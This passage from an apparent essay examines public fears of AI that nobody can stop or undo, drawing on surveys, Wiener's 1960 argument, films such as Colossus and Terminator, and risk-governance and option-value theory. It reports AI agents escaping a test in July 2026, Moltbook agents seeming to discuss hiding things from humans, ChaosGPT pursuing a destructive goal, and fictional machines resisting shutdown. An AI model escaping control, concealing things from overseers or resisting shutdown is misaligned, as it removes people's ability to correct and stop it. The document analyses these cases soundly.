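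The best-documented explanation is that AI is a tool in bad or careless hands. One American wrote that it is a "hammer that can either be used to build or destroy things". A man in his forties told Pew that criminals could fake people's faces and voices, and that "innocent people could be framed". The comparison with nuclear weapons also fits this explanation, as does a British interviewee's forecast of "greed, war, market corruption and collapse". In the YouGov interviews, worries about misuse were more common than worries about catastrophe. Pew found the opposite order, with worries about control ahead of those about misuse, but it counted false information separately, and people spread much of that on purpose.

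Whether harm from a tool is irreversible depends on the tool and how somebody uses it. A court can clear a person framed by a faked recording, though perhaps only after years in prison, but nobody can bring back the people killed in a nuclear strike. This explanation also fits poorly with the claim that nobody could say who caused the harm. If a criminal is using the tool, there is somebody to find, and investigators face the usual problem that criminals hide.

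Few people explain why AI harm would be untraceable. One American compared AI to the man behind the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*, working out of sight until things go wrong and "everyone will blame each other". In the British interviews about the next ten years, a man over 55 thought that AI could speed up military decisions and remove people from them, so the public might "never know why certain things might have happened" and have no chance to object. Both answers are as much about people hiding what happened as about AI being hard to understand. In the military example, someone in the chain of command might know what happened and not tell the public.

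Permanence gets even less attention. Many of the published answers predict something dreadful, but hardly any discuss whether people could undo the harm. The researchers didn't ask about this. They asked what AI is like, what the main risk is or what people would tell its makers, and someone can answer all of these at length without considering repair. A person who says "apocalyptic" presumably thinks the harm would be permanent, but we can't tell whether someone who says "runaway train" thinks so too.

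### Does human-like wording make people more afraid?

News articles often describe AI systems as thinking, deciding or wanting. Critics say this gives readers false ideas about what the systems are. If so, it could encourage the explanation that the machine follows its own course, and make the machine seem responsible for what its makers and users do.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on American participants between January and May 2026. ("Anthropomorphic" language attributes human characteristics to nonhuman things.) Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five randomly assigned packets, each containing seven or eight pages of excerpts from real articles. Two packets were about large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and two were about recommendation systems,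 which choose what to show people on sites such as Netflix. For each subject, one packet used human-like wording and the other presented the same content in mechanical terms. For example, one version had the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, which the researchers called Doomsday, contained unaltered passages about catastrophic risks.

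On loss of control, people rated how far they agreed with statements about sufficiently advanced systems, such as "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". On responsibility, they read about a harm and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself from most to least responsible. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gave the wrong opening hours and a customer arrived to find the restaurant closed. Other cases had higher stakes. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine on a reading test, which left 815 participants, 97 of whom had read the Doomsday packet.

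They analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the data are ten times as probable if the effect exists as if it doesn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can produce evidence *against* an effect or show that the data are too weak to decide.

When both subjects were analysed together, the human-like wording made little or no difference. Twelve of the 13 measures favoured no effect, including loss of control and all three responsibility rankings, and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, the data were inconclusive on whether the wording changed views on loss of control, or on the responsibility of users and of the AI system itself. This is the more important case, because language models are what most people now mean by AI.

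Readers of the Doomsday packet took a more negative view of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and became less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor of 37). They ranked users and developers about as responsible as before. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising because the packet compares AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Perhaps people can come to think worse of AI without becoming more certain that nobody could switch it off.

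The experiment may also not have been sensitive enough to detect the change. The Doomsday group was small, and the statements about control before the reading differed from those after it, always in the same order, so the difference between the questions could have hidden a real shift. Hou and colleagues add that the effects of wording might build up over months of exposure, which a single session cannot show.

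Participants also wrote a short description of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. Those who read the doomsday material used more human-like language the second time. The researchers call this evidence strong, but they report a factor of only 2.7 and call 2.9 weak elsewhere in the same analysis.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard University, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. Audience questions followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what the audience believed before and after the event.

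The question about extinction or permanent disempowerment came from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, with the added assumption that companies carry on largely unimpeded. People answered by choosing one of seven ranges. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which was the smallest possible rise because these figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges (40–60% and 60–80%). The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of the participants gave a higher answer afterwards, 7% gave a lower one and 61% gave the same answer.

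Newcomers were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Before the event, people's familiarity with the subject had made no clear difference to their estimates, so the gap between newcomers and experts opened during the evening. Newcomers may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, or they may not yet have known the replies, and the survey results fit both explanations.

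These people chose to attend an evening about a book with that title, and their estimates beforehand were already ten times the researchers' median of 5%, although the researchers' question did not include the assumption about companies. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have led the audience to give higher figures after the talk, though the poll was anonymous. The speaker is also one of the study's two authors, and no comparison group heard a different talk. The result shows that an hour of argument can modestly change some willing listeners' views that same evening, but their views a month later are unknown.

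### Do catastrophe stories crowd out present harms?

Many critics of extinction warnings think the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites several articles that make this complaint, including "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics assume that people can only worry so much, so more concern about extinction leaves less for biased software or fraud.

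Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi provide evidence against this. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people who read stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. The open-ended answers also suggest this. The man who feared that scammers would copy a child's voice mentioned loss of control immediately afterwards, and seemed to worry about both.

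The complaint concerns institutions as well as individual readers. A person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a regulator that assigns ten staff to extinction cannot also assign them to fraud. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms. Experiments on readers cannot test that claim, because the competition for money, experts and political attention takes place inside institutions.

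### Is the fear manufactured?

A harsher charge is that publicity creates the public worry. Newspapers choose the most frightening version of a story because it attracts readers. Companies warn that their own technology could end the world, which also advertises how powerful it is. On this view, people who say they fear AI are mostly repeating what they have heard from businesses that stand to profit from it.

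Some members of the public hold a version of this view. A man aged 25 to 34 told YouGov that there were "a lot of vested interests and hype around" AI, and that he expected it to be expensive and less widely used than its promoters claim. The suspicion is older than the current boom. Cave and colleagues quote the AI researcher Margaret Boden, who wrote in 2016 that over-enthusiastic predictions from some AI professionals had "excited, and sometimes terrified, journalists and commentators". They also quote a 2018 report from the UK House of Lords, which found many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality".

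The experiments support part of the charge, since they suggest that someone who wanted to make the public more afraid could have some success. Frightening articles made people's view of AI more negative within one session, stories about extinction raised concern about extinction, and a single speaker changed the views of a good share of the newcomers in his audience.

Publicity is unlikely to account for the whole worry. When Cave and colleagues asked people what AI was, 7.7% volunteered some anxiety instead of, or along with, an explanation. Thirty-six of the answers were as short as "scary" or "creepy". The survey took place years before ChatGPT, and before the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in May 2023. Such company warnings cannot have caused fears that people already had, although films and newspapers could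 have.

The newspapers' influence is not straightforward either. Cave and colleagues note that British tabloids often illustrated even harmless AI news with pictures of the robot from *The Terminator*. They were surprised to find that people with lower incomes and less education, who are the most likely to read tabloids, were *less* likely to have heard of the idea of machines overpowering humans (39%, compared with 47% of the better-off). This is only a hint that the pictures did not make the idea more familiar, because nobody recorded which papers the respondents read.

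People also draw on their own experience to explain their worries. A teacher told Pew that children would stop struggling with hard problems, and other people described scams and lost work. Biały and colleagues found that attitudes vary with how people might encounter AI and how much they trust the institutions using it. People tend to welcome AI that helps a doctor make a diagnosis and to distrust AI that replaces someone's judgement or watches them. A general scare would probably have produced more uniform opinions. However, people have the least personal experience to draw on when they worry about irreparable catastrophe, so there they depend most on what others tell them.

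None of these studies tests the part of the charge that concerns companies. To test it, researchers would have to attribute the same warning to an AI company for some people and an independent scientist for others, compare their responses, and question them again months later. Even a large difference would show only that people trust one source more than another, not that companies issue warnings to frighten people or that the warnings are false. A company's commercial interest is a good reason to seek a second opinion, but it does not determine whether its warning is true.

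## Where did the picture of a connected machine nobody can stop come from?

People imagined machines that nobody could stop long before any company sold an AI model. In the Victorian era, when the most advanced machines still ran on steam, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines might take control of mankind. The five claims became part of this picture later and at different times, some through fiction and some through real weapons and computers.

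The connected machine appears in Fredric Brown's very short story *Answer* (1954). Engineers have linked the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one, and a man named Dwar Ev throws the switch. His colleague asks the machine whether there is a God, and it replies, "Yes, now there is a God." Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning strikes him down and fuses it shut, so nobody can break the connection.

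Brown's story contains the claim about connection and a crude form of the one about permanence, but not the other three. The computers don't improve over time, harm doesn't spread from place to place, and everyone watching knows who threw the switch. The story is closer to a joke than an argument, since Brown gives no reason why joining computers together would produce a mind, let alone one that controls the weather.

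### Wiener on machines that are too fast to stop

The argument came six years later from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who had pioneered cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, he complained that "the man in the street" was too relaxed. Ordinary people, he thought, assumed that only what someone had put into a machine could come out of it, and that people could therefore always interfere with it.

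Wiener was concerned with how fast machines work, not how fast the technology improves. A machine can finish a task before anybody understands what it is doing, even if it is no cleverer than a person. He accepted that people could probably understand any machine they built "sooner or later", but the damage might be done by then, just as a driver with working brakes can react too slowly to avoid hitting a wall.

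Wiener also pointed to machines that learn, such as a checkers program from IBM. The program compared the games it had won with those it had lost and adjusted how much weight it gave to things like losing a piece. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines lose "completely effective control" of them.

Wiener added that an off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work well but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. People in charge of a fast machine may likewise "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Unlike the switch in Brown's story, which breaks, the one Wiener described still works, but nobody uses it in time.

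The harm in Wiener's examples comes from machines that follow instructions too literally. A bottle factory set to produce as much as possible could bankrupt its owner before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could win on points and destroy the country it was supposed to defend. Wiener wrote that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot intervene before it is complete, they had better be sure they have given the machine the purpose they really want.

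### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that somebody has not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

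Wiener's argument does not depend on machines having a will, and Samuel may well have been right that the machines of 1960 had none. Wiener's factory owner goes bankrupt because his machines do exactly what he asked. Even if everything a machine produces comes from what someone put into it, that person may not know what it will produce, as when Samuel lost to a program whose rules he had written.

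Samuel's premise also fits today's AI poorly, because developers train a model instead of writing out its rules. Nobody specifies in advance how the developers' intentions will lead to the model's apparent ones, though Samuel could reply that the model's still derive from theirs because they choose the data and the goal. Wiener's point about the switch holds up better. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, the company did not know at first that it needed to stop anything.

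Wiener's argument also has gaps. He puts "fast" and "irrevocable" together, but speed only removes the chance to prevent a harm. It does not make the harm harder to repair, and the factory owner could at least melt down his bottles. Wiener also overlooks that one machine could watch another. A device that counted the stock and halted the production line would have saved the factory, working as fast as the line did. His warning applies only if people use machines they cannot interrupt, and he does not show that they have to. He also does not discuss harm that spreads between connected machines.

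Samuel did not change his mind. Commenting on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and the fears behind them "largely unjustified", arguing that the computer had done so much for human progress. Two decades without the sort of disaster Wiener described is good evidence that the computers of that time were not very dangerous, but much weaker evidence about more capable ones. Samuel suspected that Wiener would have been even more worried if he had foreseen how powerful computer chips would become.

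### Weapons nobody could call back

Wiener's war-game example was topical because missiles were then replacing bombers, a change Hong (2004) describes in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*. A president who had sent out bombers would have had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return. With missiles he would have had a few minutes to decide, and nobody could recall a missile after firing it. The claim that harm could not be undone therefore had a basis in fact that had nothing to do with intelligent computers.

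People also worried about what the missiles might be connected to. In Pomona, California, test launches near the city made automatic garage doors fly open, according to Hong, and residents wondered whether opening a garage door might launch a missile. The question was sensible, since they had seen one system affect the other. A missile would not necessarily react to stray signals just because a cheap door opener did, but only somebody who knew how the launch controls worked could have reassured them.

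In the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), a tiny component burns out at an American command centre, leading to a larger fault and finally to a hydrogen bomb falling on Moscow. The plot is an early version of the third claim, because a small local failure spreads through a connected system before anyone can contain it.

In February 1964, in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, the interviewer asked Wiener whether talk of robots taking over the earth was science fiction. He said it was, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to the machines. That exception is close to what specialists now call passive loss of control. Asked if it was too late to halt automation, he replied that computers were "an irreversible piece of knowledge", like the fruit that Adam and Eve ate.

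In his 1960 article he had worried about actions that nobody could take back, but now he was talking about an invention that nobody could forget. He did not think people had to use everything they knew how to build, and pointed out that they had held back before. Robert Fano, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the same magazine that stopping computers would be like trying to keep a river from reaching the sea, though one could build dams. He also compared a computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands. People who now describe AI as a force that has been released, or as a tool in bad hands, are using comparisons that were already in print in 1964.

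### Why the switch fails in the films

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government hands control of its nuclear weapons to a computer. To protect it from enemies, the designers put it deep inside a mountain with its own reactor, so they cannot reach it either. The computer, Colossus, finds a Soviet counterpart and asks for a link. The two machines begin with simple arithmetic such as 2 × 1 = 2 and are soon exchanging mathematics that no human can follow. When the governments cut the link, both computers launch missiles until the link is restored.

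*Colossus* introduces the modern claim that a machine becomes very capable very fast. It also gives a better reason than lightning for why nobody can turn the machine off. Governments do protect their command systems against attack, and anyone who holds hostages can make trying to stop them too dangerous. But the film can't have frightened many people directly. It took about $309,000 at the American cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked, while *WarGames* took about $125 million in 1983.

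In *WarGames* a teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer prepares to fight the war for real. The officers cannot safely unplug it because of a sensible defence against surprise attack: the computers in the missile silos would treat the silence as a sign that an enemy had destroyed headquarters, and would launch. The military computer stops its attack after it simulates every possible nuclear war and finds none that anybody can win. People recover from this fictional loss of control with less damage than from any of the others.

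A character in *The Terminator* (1984) describes the defence computer Skynet as "hooked into everything" and says it decided humanity's fate "in a microsecond". In the 1991 sequel, Skynet's operators try to shut it down, and it fires missiles at Russia because it expects Russia to fire back at America.

*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) is the first of these works to contain all five claims. A virus is spreading through the world's computer networks, and the military activates Skynet to remove it. The virus is Skynet itself, so the officers trying to find the cause of the trouble give it control of their weapons. The heroes reach a bunker where they expect to destroy Skynet's central computer, but there isn't one, because Skynet is software running on machines all over the world.

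The lack of a central machine to shut down is the most realistic of these explanations, since it is very hard to delete a program from every computer that has a copy. It is less realistic for a large AI model than for a virus, because the most capable models need expensive, specialised hardware, while a virus can be small enough to run almost anywhere.

Even in these films, regaining control does not undo the harm. In the future that the first film describes, human fighters destroy Skynet's defence network in 2029, but by then most of humanity is dead. Undoing those deaths would take a time machine, and the plots are about time travel. The heroes of the second film destroy the research that leads to Skynet, but in the third they learn that they have only delayed it. In a later sequel, *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), they have prevented Skynet altogether, but somebody builds a similar system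 anyway. Wiener had made the same point about knowledge that nobody can forget.

### From the Morris worm to Moltbook

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. Thousands of machines slowed to a crawl, largely because a mistake made the program copy itself far more often than he had intended. The Morris worm was the first self-spreading program to be widely reported in the news, and it showed that a program could spread across a network without being intelligent. It did not show that such a program would be untraceable, since investigators identified Morris within days and a jury convicted him in 1990.

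Chatbots became connected in early 2023. At first ChatGPT could answer only from what it had learned in training. In February Microsoft introduced a chatbot that could search the web, and in March OpenAI announced plug-ins that let ChatGPT browse web pages and use other companies' services.

That same month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The letter described an "out-of-control race" between developers, which tied the loss of control to the speed of AI progress. It was about losing control of a whole society rather than of one machine, as in the films. It did not explain how the loss would happen or whether anyone could reverse it, and the companies did not pause.

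Soon afterwards a developer released AutoGPT, a free program that used OpenAI's models to break a goal into steps and carry them out. Somebody used it to make ChaosGPT, which they told to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted hostile messages on Twitter, but achieved nothing else. The example fits Samuel's argument, because the intention was entirely human. ChaosGPT had an internet connection and a harmful goal, but it lacked the ability to do much with them.

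By early 2026 agents could do more. OpenClaw, a free agent that people install on their own computers, can read files, send messages and run commands if they let it. In January many of these agents joined Moltbook, a new discussion site where AI agents post and people watch. People quickly shared screenshots of posts in which agents seemed to discuss hiding things from humans. The posts are poor evidence of what the agents would do unprompted, because people could tell their agents what to post or pose as agents themselves. The models behind the agents had also learned from human writing, which includes many stories about scheming machines.

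OpenClaw resembles the Skynet of 2003 in that copies run on many people's computers and nobody can switch them all off at once. But many of those copies send requests to models in a few companies' data centres, and those companies can refuse the requests.

### Have the films changed what people think?

In an Associated Press report printed in the Los Angeles Times, Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, said of *The Terminator* that "people relate to that". He may be right, but people can also mention a famous film because it quickly explains their fear to a stranger, even if the fear didn't come from the film. Theusch's own main worry was about his job.

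The timing suggests that the films are not the main cause. Nearly all of the rise in concern that Pew has measured among Americans came in the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The three best-known *Terminator* films were between 19 and 38 years old by then, too old to explain a sudden rise by themselves. ChatGPT is a much more likely cause. The films could still have influenced how people interpreted it, and the polls cannot rule that out. A proper test would show a film to some people and not to others, then question both groups months later.

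The film *WarGames* clearly had an effect on one viewer, President Ronald Reagan. He watched it in June 1983 and asked his most senior general whether somebody could really break into the military's computers like that. The general looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security in 1984.

### Is it only science fiction?

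People have associated the worry with fiction for decades. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) linked the fear of machines to the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids in science-fiction magazines. The usual reply to those who still dismiss the worry as science fiction is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Reagan's question, for example, came from a film, but the general did not rely on the film to answer it.

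That reply is correct, but the origin of a belief can still matter to the person who holds it. Somebody who expects AI to seize the world's missiles only because they saw it happen in a film has no evidence for it, since the writers chose that plot because it was exciting. Realising this should make them less confident, though it need not change the view of somebody who has other reasons for the same belief.

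Samuel noted that Wiener saw no great harm in computers in 1952, when he believed they would always be severely limited. Wiener became alarmed later. In his 1960 article, he based his argument on a program that had beaten its programmer and on the difference between human and machine reaction times. He also told the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, but his argument didn't depend on it.

Some parts of the picture come almost entirely from fiction. Brown's machine acquires a mind when somebody throws a switch, and Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 one morning and turns on humanity. None of the five claims depends on a sudden awakening or on hatred of humanity. Without them, there are still machines that act faster than their supervisors, missiles that nobody can recall and a worm that spread further than its author intended. The objection is therefore much stronger against people who expect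 a machine to wake up and turn on its makers than against people who worry about speed and connections.

Fiction can also make the full argument seem more likely than it is. Any step in the argument might fail in reality, but every step has to hold in a film, because there would be no story if an engineer noticed the virus on the first day and restored everything from a backup.

It is also a mistake to treat fiction as a forecast. Science fiction writers have imagined thousands of futures, so a few were bound to look familiar eventually. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times described the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction", which can make it sound as if those writers had foreseen it.

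## Why does "cannot be undone" weigh so heavily in judgements of risk?

People fear some dangers much more than others, for reasons that have little to do with films. A nuclear power station frightens many people more than the drive to work, although the drive is more likely to kill them. Psychologists have spent about five decades measuring how people judge such risks. Economists have studied how people ought to decide, and have worked out when it is sensible to pay extra to avoid a step that cannot be reversed. These are separate questions, because a fear can be normal without being justified.

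### How psychologists measure dread

The usual way to study how people judge risk is the psychometric approach, in which people rate many dangers on the same scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. In *How safe is safe enough* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people, who were members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses, to rate 30 activities and technologies for overall risk and on nine characteristics. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* lists these as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it takes effect, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how much control people have, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how severe the consequences are.

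The researchers then averaged the ratings, which gave each danger nine numbers. Some of these numbers rise and fall together. For example, people usually dread dangers that they think could kill many at once. Factor analysis, a statistical method, finds such groups of related scales and replaces each group with one underlying score.

In *Perception of Risk*, his 1987 article in *Science*, Paul Slovic mapped 81 hazards by their scores on two factors, "dread" and "unknown". The unknown factor covers dangers that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood. Dread includes loss of control and catastrophic potential. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* also lists being "not easily reduced", unfairness and danger to future generations under dread. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier people say it is and the more strictly they want governments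 to regulate it.

AI seems likely to fall in the corner of the map where both scores are high. Nuclear power was already there in the 1970s, with ratings at or near the bad extreme on almost every scale. Experts and the public rated it similarly on the nine characteristics. But experts judged overall risk mostly by how many people a technology kills in a year, and the public did not. The two groups partly disagreed about which features of a danger should count as risk.

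None of the nine original scales measures whether harm can be undone. "Not easily reduced" is close, but it concerns how hard it is to reduce the danger beforehand. Seat belts and speed limits make driving less dangerous, but they can't help someone who has already died in a crash. The control scale concerns only whether the person exposed can control the risk. A plane passenger has almost no control in this sense, even when the pilot has plenty. Permanence does contribute to dread indirectly, because death is permanent and damage to future generations lasts a long time. The approach therefore shows that people fear dangers with several features that often accompany irreversible harm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of irreversibility itself.

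The evidence is also messier than the two-factor map suggests. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, on nine of the usual scales. One combination of scales, made up largely of dread and deadliness, correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought something was. The second combination mattered little more than the third, fourth or fifth, and it did not match the old "unknown" factor. Newness and lack of knowledge were related at least as strongly to the first combination. In *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate factor for half of the risks studied, instead of joining dread.

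Together, the nine scales explained 82% of the differences in average perceived risk between Hussain and colleagues' 1,004 items. Adding data on the words people associate with each item raised the figure to 91%, so the scales miss part of what goes into people's judgements. Hussain and colleagues point out that researchers chose the scales in advance and could have left out a feature that matters to the public. Irreversibility could be one such feature, but these data can't be used to tell.

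### What the approach has found about AI

Most psychometric studies of AI have asked about risk and benefit rather than dread. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines how the public weighs one against the other, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares Germany with China, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024) compares the public with academic AI experts. All three build on earlier findings that, for many technologies, people who think something is useful also tend to think it is safe.

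Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, found the same pattern in a preliminary study of 291 people, who were 27 years old on average and came mostly from Europe. On scales from 1 to 5, they gave AI 3.0 for its risk to society and 3.9 for its value. The correlation between the two was fairly weak (−0.31), so many people must have thought AI was both valuable and risky. The researchers then had people rate the most familiar of 95 AI applications, and were surprised that medical uses such as assisted surgery were rated the riskiest. This may be because surgical mistakes are often permanent, even though they harm one patient at a time and so should be less dreaded than a catastrophe. But the people rating them could simply have been thinking of how badly a patient can be hurt.

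Usefulness seems to matter more than fear in people's overall view of AI. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes research that found this across a wide range of applications. Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi on stories about extinction, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, also count against a simple theory of dread. According to DIZH, a digital research programme run by universities in Zurich, people were more concerned about immediate problems such as job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity.

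Extinction should have come first if people cared only about how catastrophic and permanent a harm would be. Their concern presumably also depends on how likely they think the harm is, and many of them find job losses easier to believe in. People can give a danger more weight because it cannot be undone, but they still seem to ask whether it is real.

### Is AI a Pandora's box?

Some specialists treat irreversibility as a separate feature of risk. In *Prometheus Unbound*, Klinke and Renn (1999) proposed that governments should judge risks by eight criteria. They started with the usual two, the amount of damage and its probability, and added uncertainty, how widely the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether anyone can restore the earlier state, how long the damage takes to appear, and how strongly the public is likely to react. They thought six combinations of these criteria covered most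 of the serious cases, and named each combination after a figure in Greek mythology.

| Class | What distinguishes it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Great damage, low probability | Nuclear power, large dams |
| Cyclops | Great damage, uncertain probability | Earthquakes, nuclear early-warning systems |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Some uses of genetic engineering |
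| Pandora's box | Both uncertain, with damage that is widespread, lasting and irreversible | Long-lived organic pollutants |
| Cassandra | Great damage, high probability, long delay | Climate change |
| Medusa | Experts see little danger, but the public is alarmed | Electromagnetic fields |

The public worry about AI partly fits Klinke and Renn's "Pandora's box" class of risks. In the myth, the evils do no damage until somebody opens the box, and then nobody can put them back. The claims about spread and permanence closely match the criteria for this class, but nothing in the scheme concerns how fast a technology improves or whether anyone can trace the harm to its source. A later paper, *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006), is more useful for the claim about connection. It describes risks with "ripple effects", whose damage reaches well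 beyond the area where it started.

Open-weight models resemble a long-lived pollutant more than any other kind of AI does, because nobody can recall them. The comparison is imperfect, since a pollutant does damage just by being in the soil or in an animal's body, whereas model weights do nothing until somebody runs them. A chatbot that a company runs on its own machines is much less like a long-lived pollutant.

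The evidence also differs. Scientists had found organic pollutants all over the world before anyone assigned them to this class, so they knew the damage would last even if they didn't know how bad it would be. Klinke and Renn put new kinds of genetic engineering under Pythia instead, because too little was known about the damage or its probability. By the same reasoning, AI as a whole belongs under Pythia until somebody shows that its harm is usually lasting and widespread.

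AI does not fit the class of risks that Klinke and Renn call Medusa, which frighten the public although experts think the danger is small. AI experts have not concluded that the danger is small, and the median researcher gives a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, which is far too high for this class. Critics who think science fiction has frightened the public are in effect treating AI as a Medusa, for which Klinke and Renn recommend research and better communication.

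Pythia and Pandora risks both call for precaution, including limits on where people use the technology and research into its effects, though the first priority for Pandora risks is to find a substitute. Confusing these two classes when classifying AI would therefore matter only moderately. Wrongly classifying AI as a Medusa risk would be more serious, because it would mean reassuring people about a danger that might be real.

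The scheme partly describes public fears and partly makes recommendations. Klinke and Renn took several of their criteria from research on how people perceive risk, but they warn that biases, anecdotes and sensational stories influence the public. They argue that weighing expected costs against expected benefits works well for familiar risks. When knowledge is lacking and the damage could be global and irreversible, they call risk aversion "absolutely appropriate". That sounds sensible, but it leaves open how much a society should give up to be cautious.

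### What it is worth to be able to change your mind

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher offered a way to calculate the value of keeping options open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, they asked when to develop wild land that could not later be restored. A decision that leaves options open has extra value because people may learn something that changes their minds. Economists now call this option value. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

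Suppose a new technology brings benefits worth £10 billion in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it brings no benefit in the second period and does £150 billion of damage if people are still using it then. People find out whether it is harmful between the two periods.

If people start using the technology now and cannot stop, they get 10 in the first period. In the second, they have a 90% chance of another 10, worth 9 on average, and a 10% chance of losing 150, an average loss of 15. The total is 10 + 9 − 15 = 4. If they wait, they get nothing in the first period and use the technology in the second only if it turns out to be safe, which is worth 9 on average. If they start now but can withdraw the technology as soon as they learn it is harmful, they get 10 + 9 = 19.

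Using the technology irreversibly is worth 4 and never using it is worth 0, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would approve it. But waiting is worth more than 4, and a technology that people can withdraw is worth 19, more than twice as much as waiting. The difference of 15 between the reversible and irreversible technology is the average damage that the ability to withdraw prevents.

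In this example, a 10% chance of losing 150 counts as no worse than a certain loss of 15, and caution is still the better choice. Extra caution about irreversible steps can therefore be rational even for a person who feels no dread.

But the result depends on the numbers. If the chance of harm were below about 6.7% (one in fifteen), using the technology at once would be better than waiting. Above 12.5%, irreversible use would be worse than never using it. People relying on an ordinary calculation would go ahead when they would do better to wait only if the chance of harm were between those two figures.

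It depends even more on whether people learn the truth before the damage is done. If they do not, the same example gives different results.

| Choice | Truth learned between periods | Truth not learned in time |
|---|---|---|
| Never use it | 0 | 0 |
| Use it now, with no way back | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 9 | 0 |
| Use it now, able to withdraw | 19 | 10 |

Someone who waits and learns nothing faces an expected gain of 9 and an expected loss of 15 in the second period, so he should not use the technology then either. He has given up the first period's benefit and gained nothing by waiting. Someone who can withdraw the technology should use it for one period and then stop, which gives him 10.

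This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the argument to justify simply delaying AI. Developers can test a model in a laboratory, but they discover many of its faults only after large numbers of people start using it. If use is the only way to learn, waiting has no value, and even irreversible use is better. Reversible use is the best choice in every version of the example. Option value therefore supports making AI reversible much more strongly than it supports only delaying it.

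The argument also depends on how likely the damage is and how large it would be, and people who worry about AI disagree about both. If someone assumes the damage would be large enough, almost any chance of it becomes unacceptable. The calculation can show which assumptions would justify caution, but the assumptions themselves have to come from elsewhere.

### Sunstein's principle

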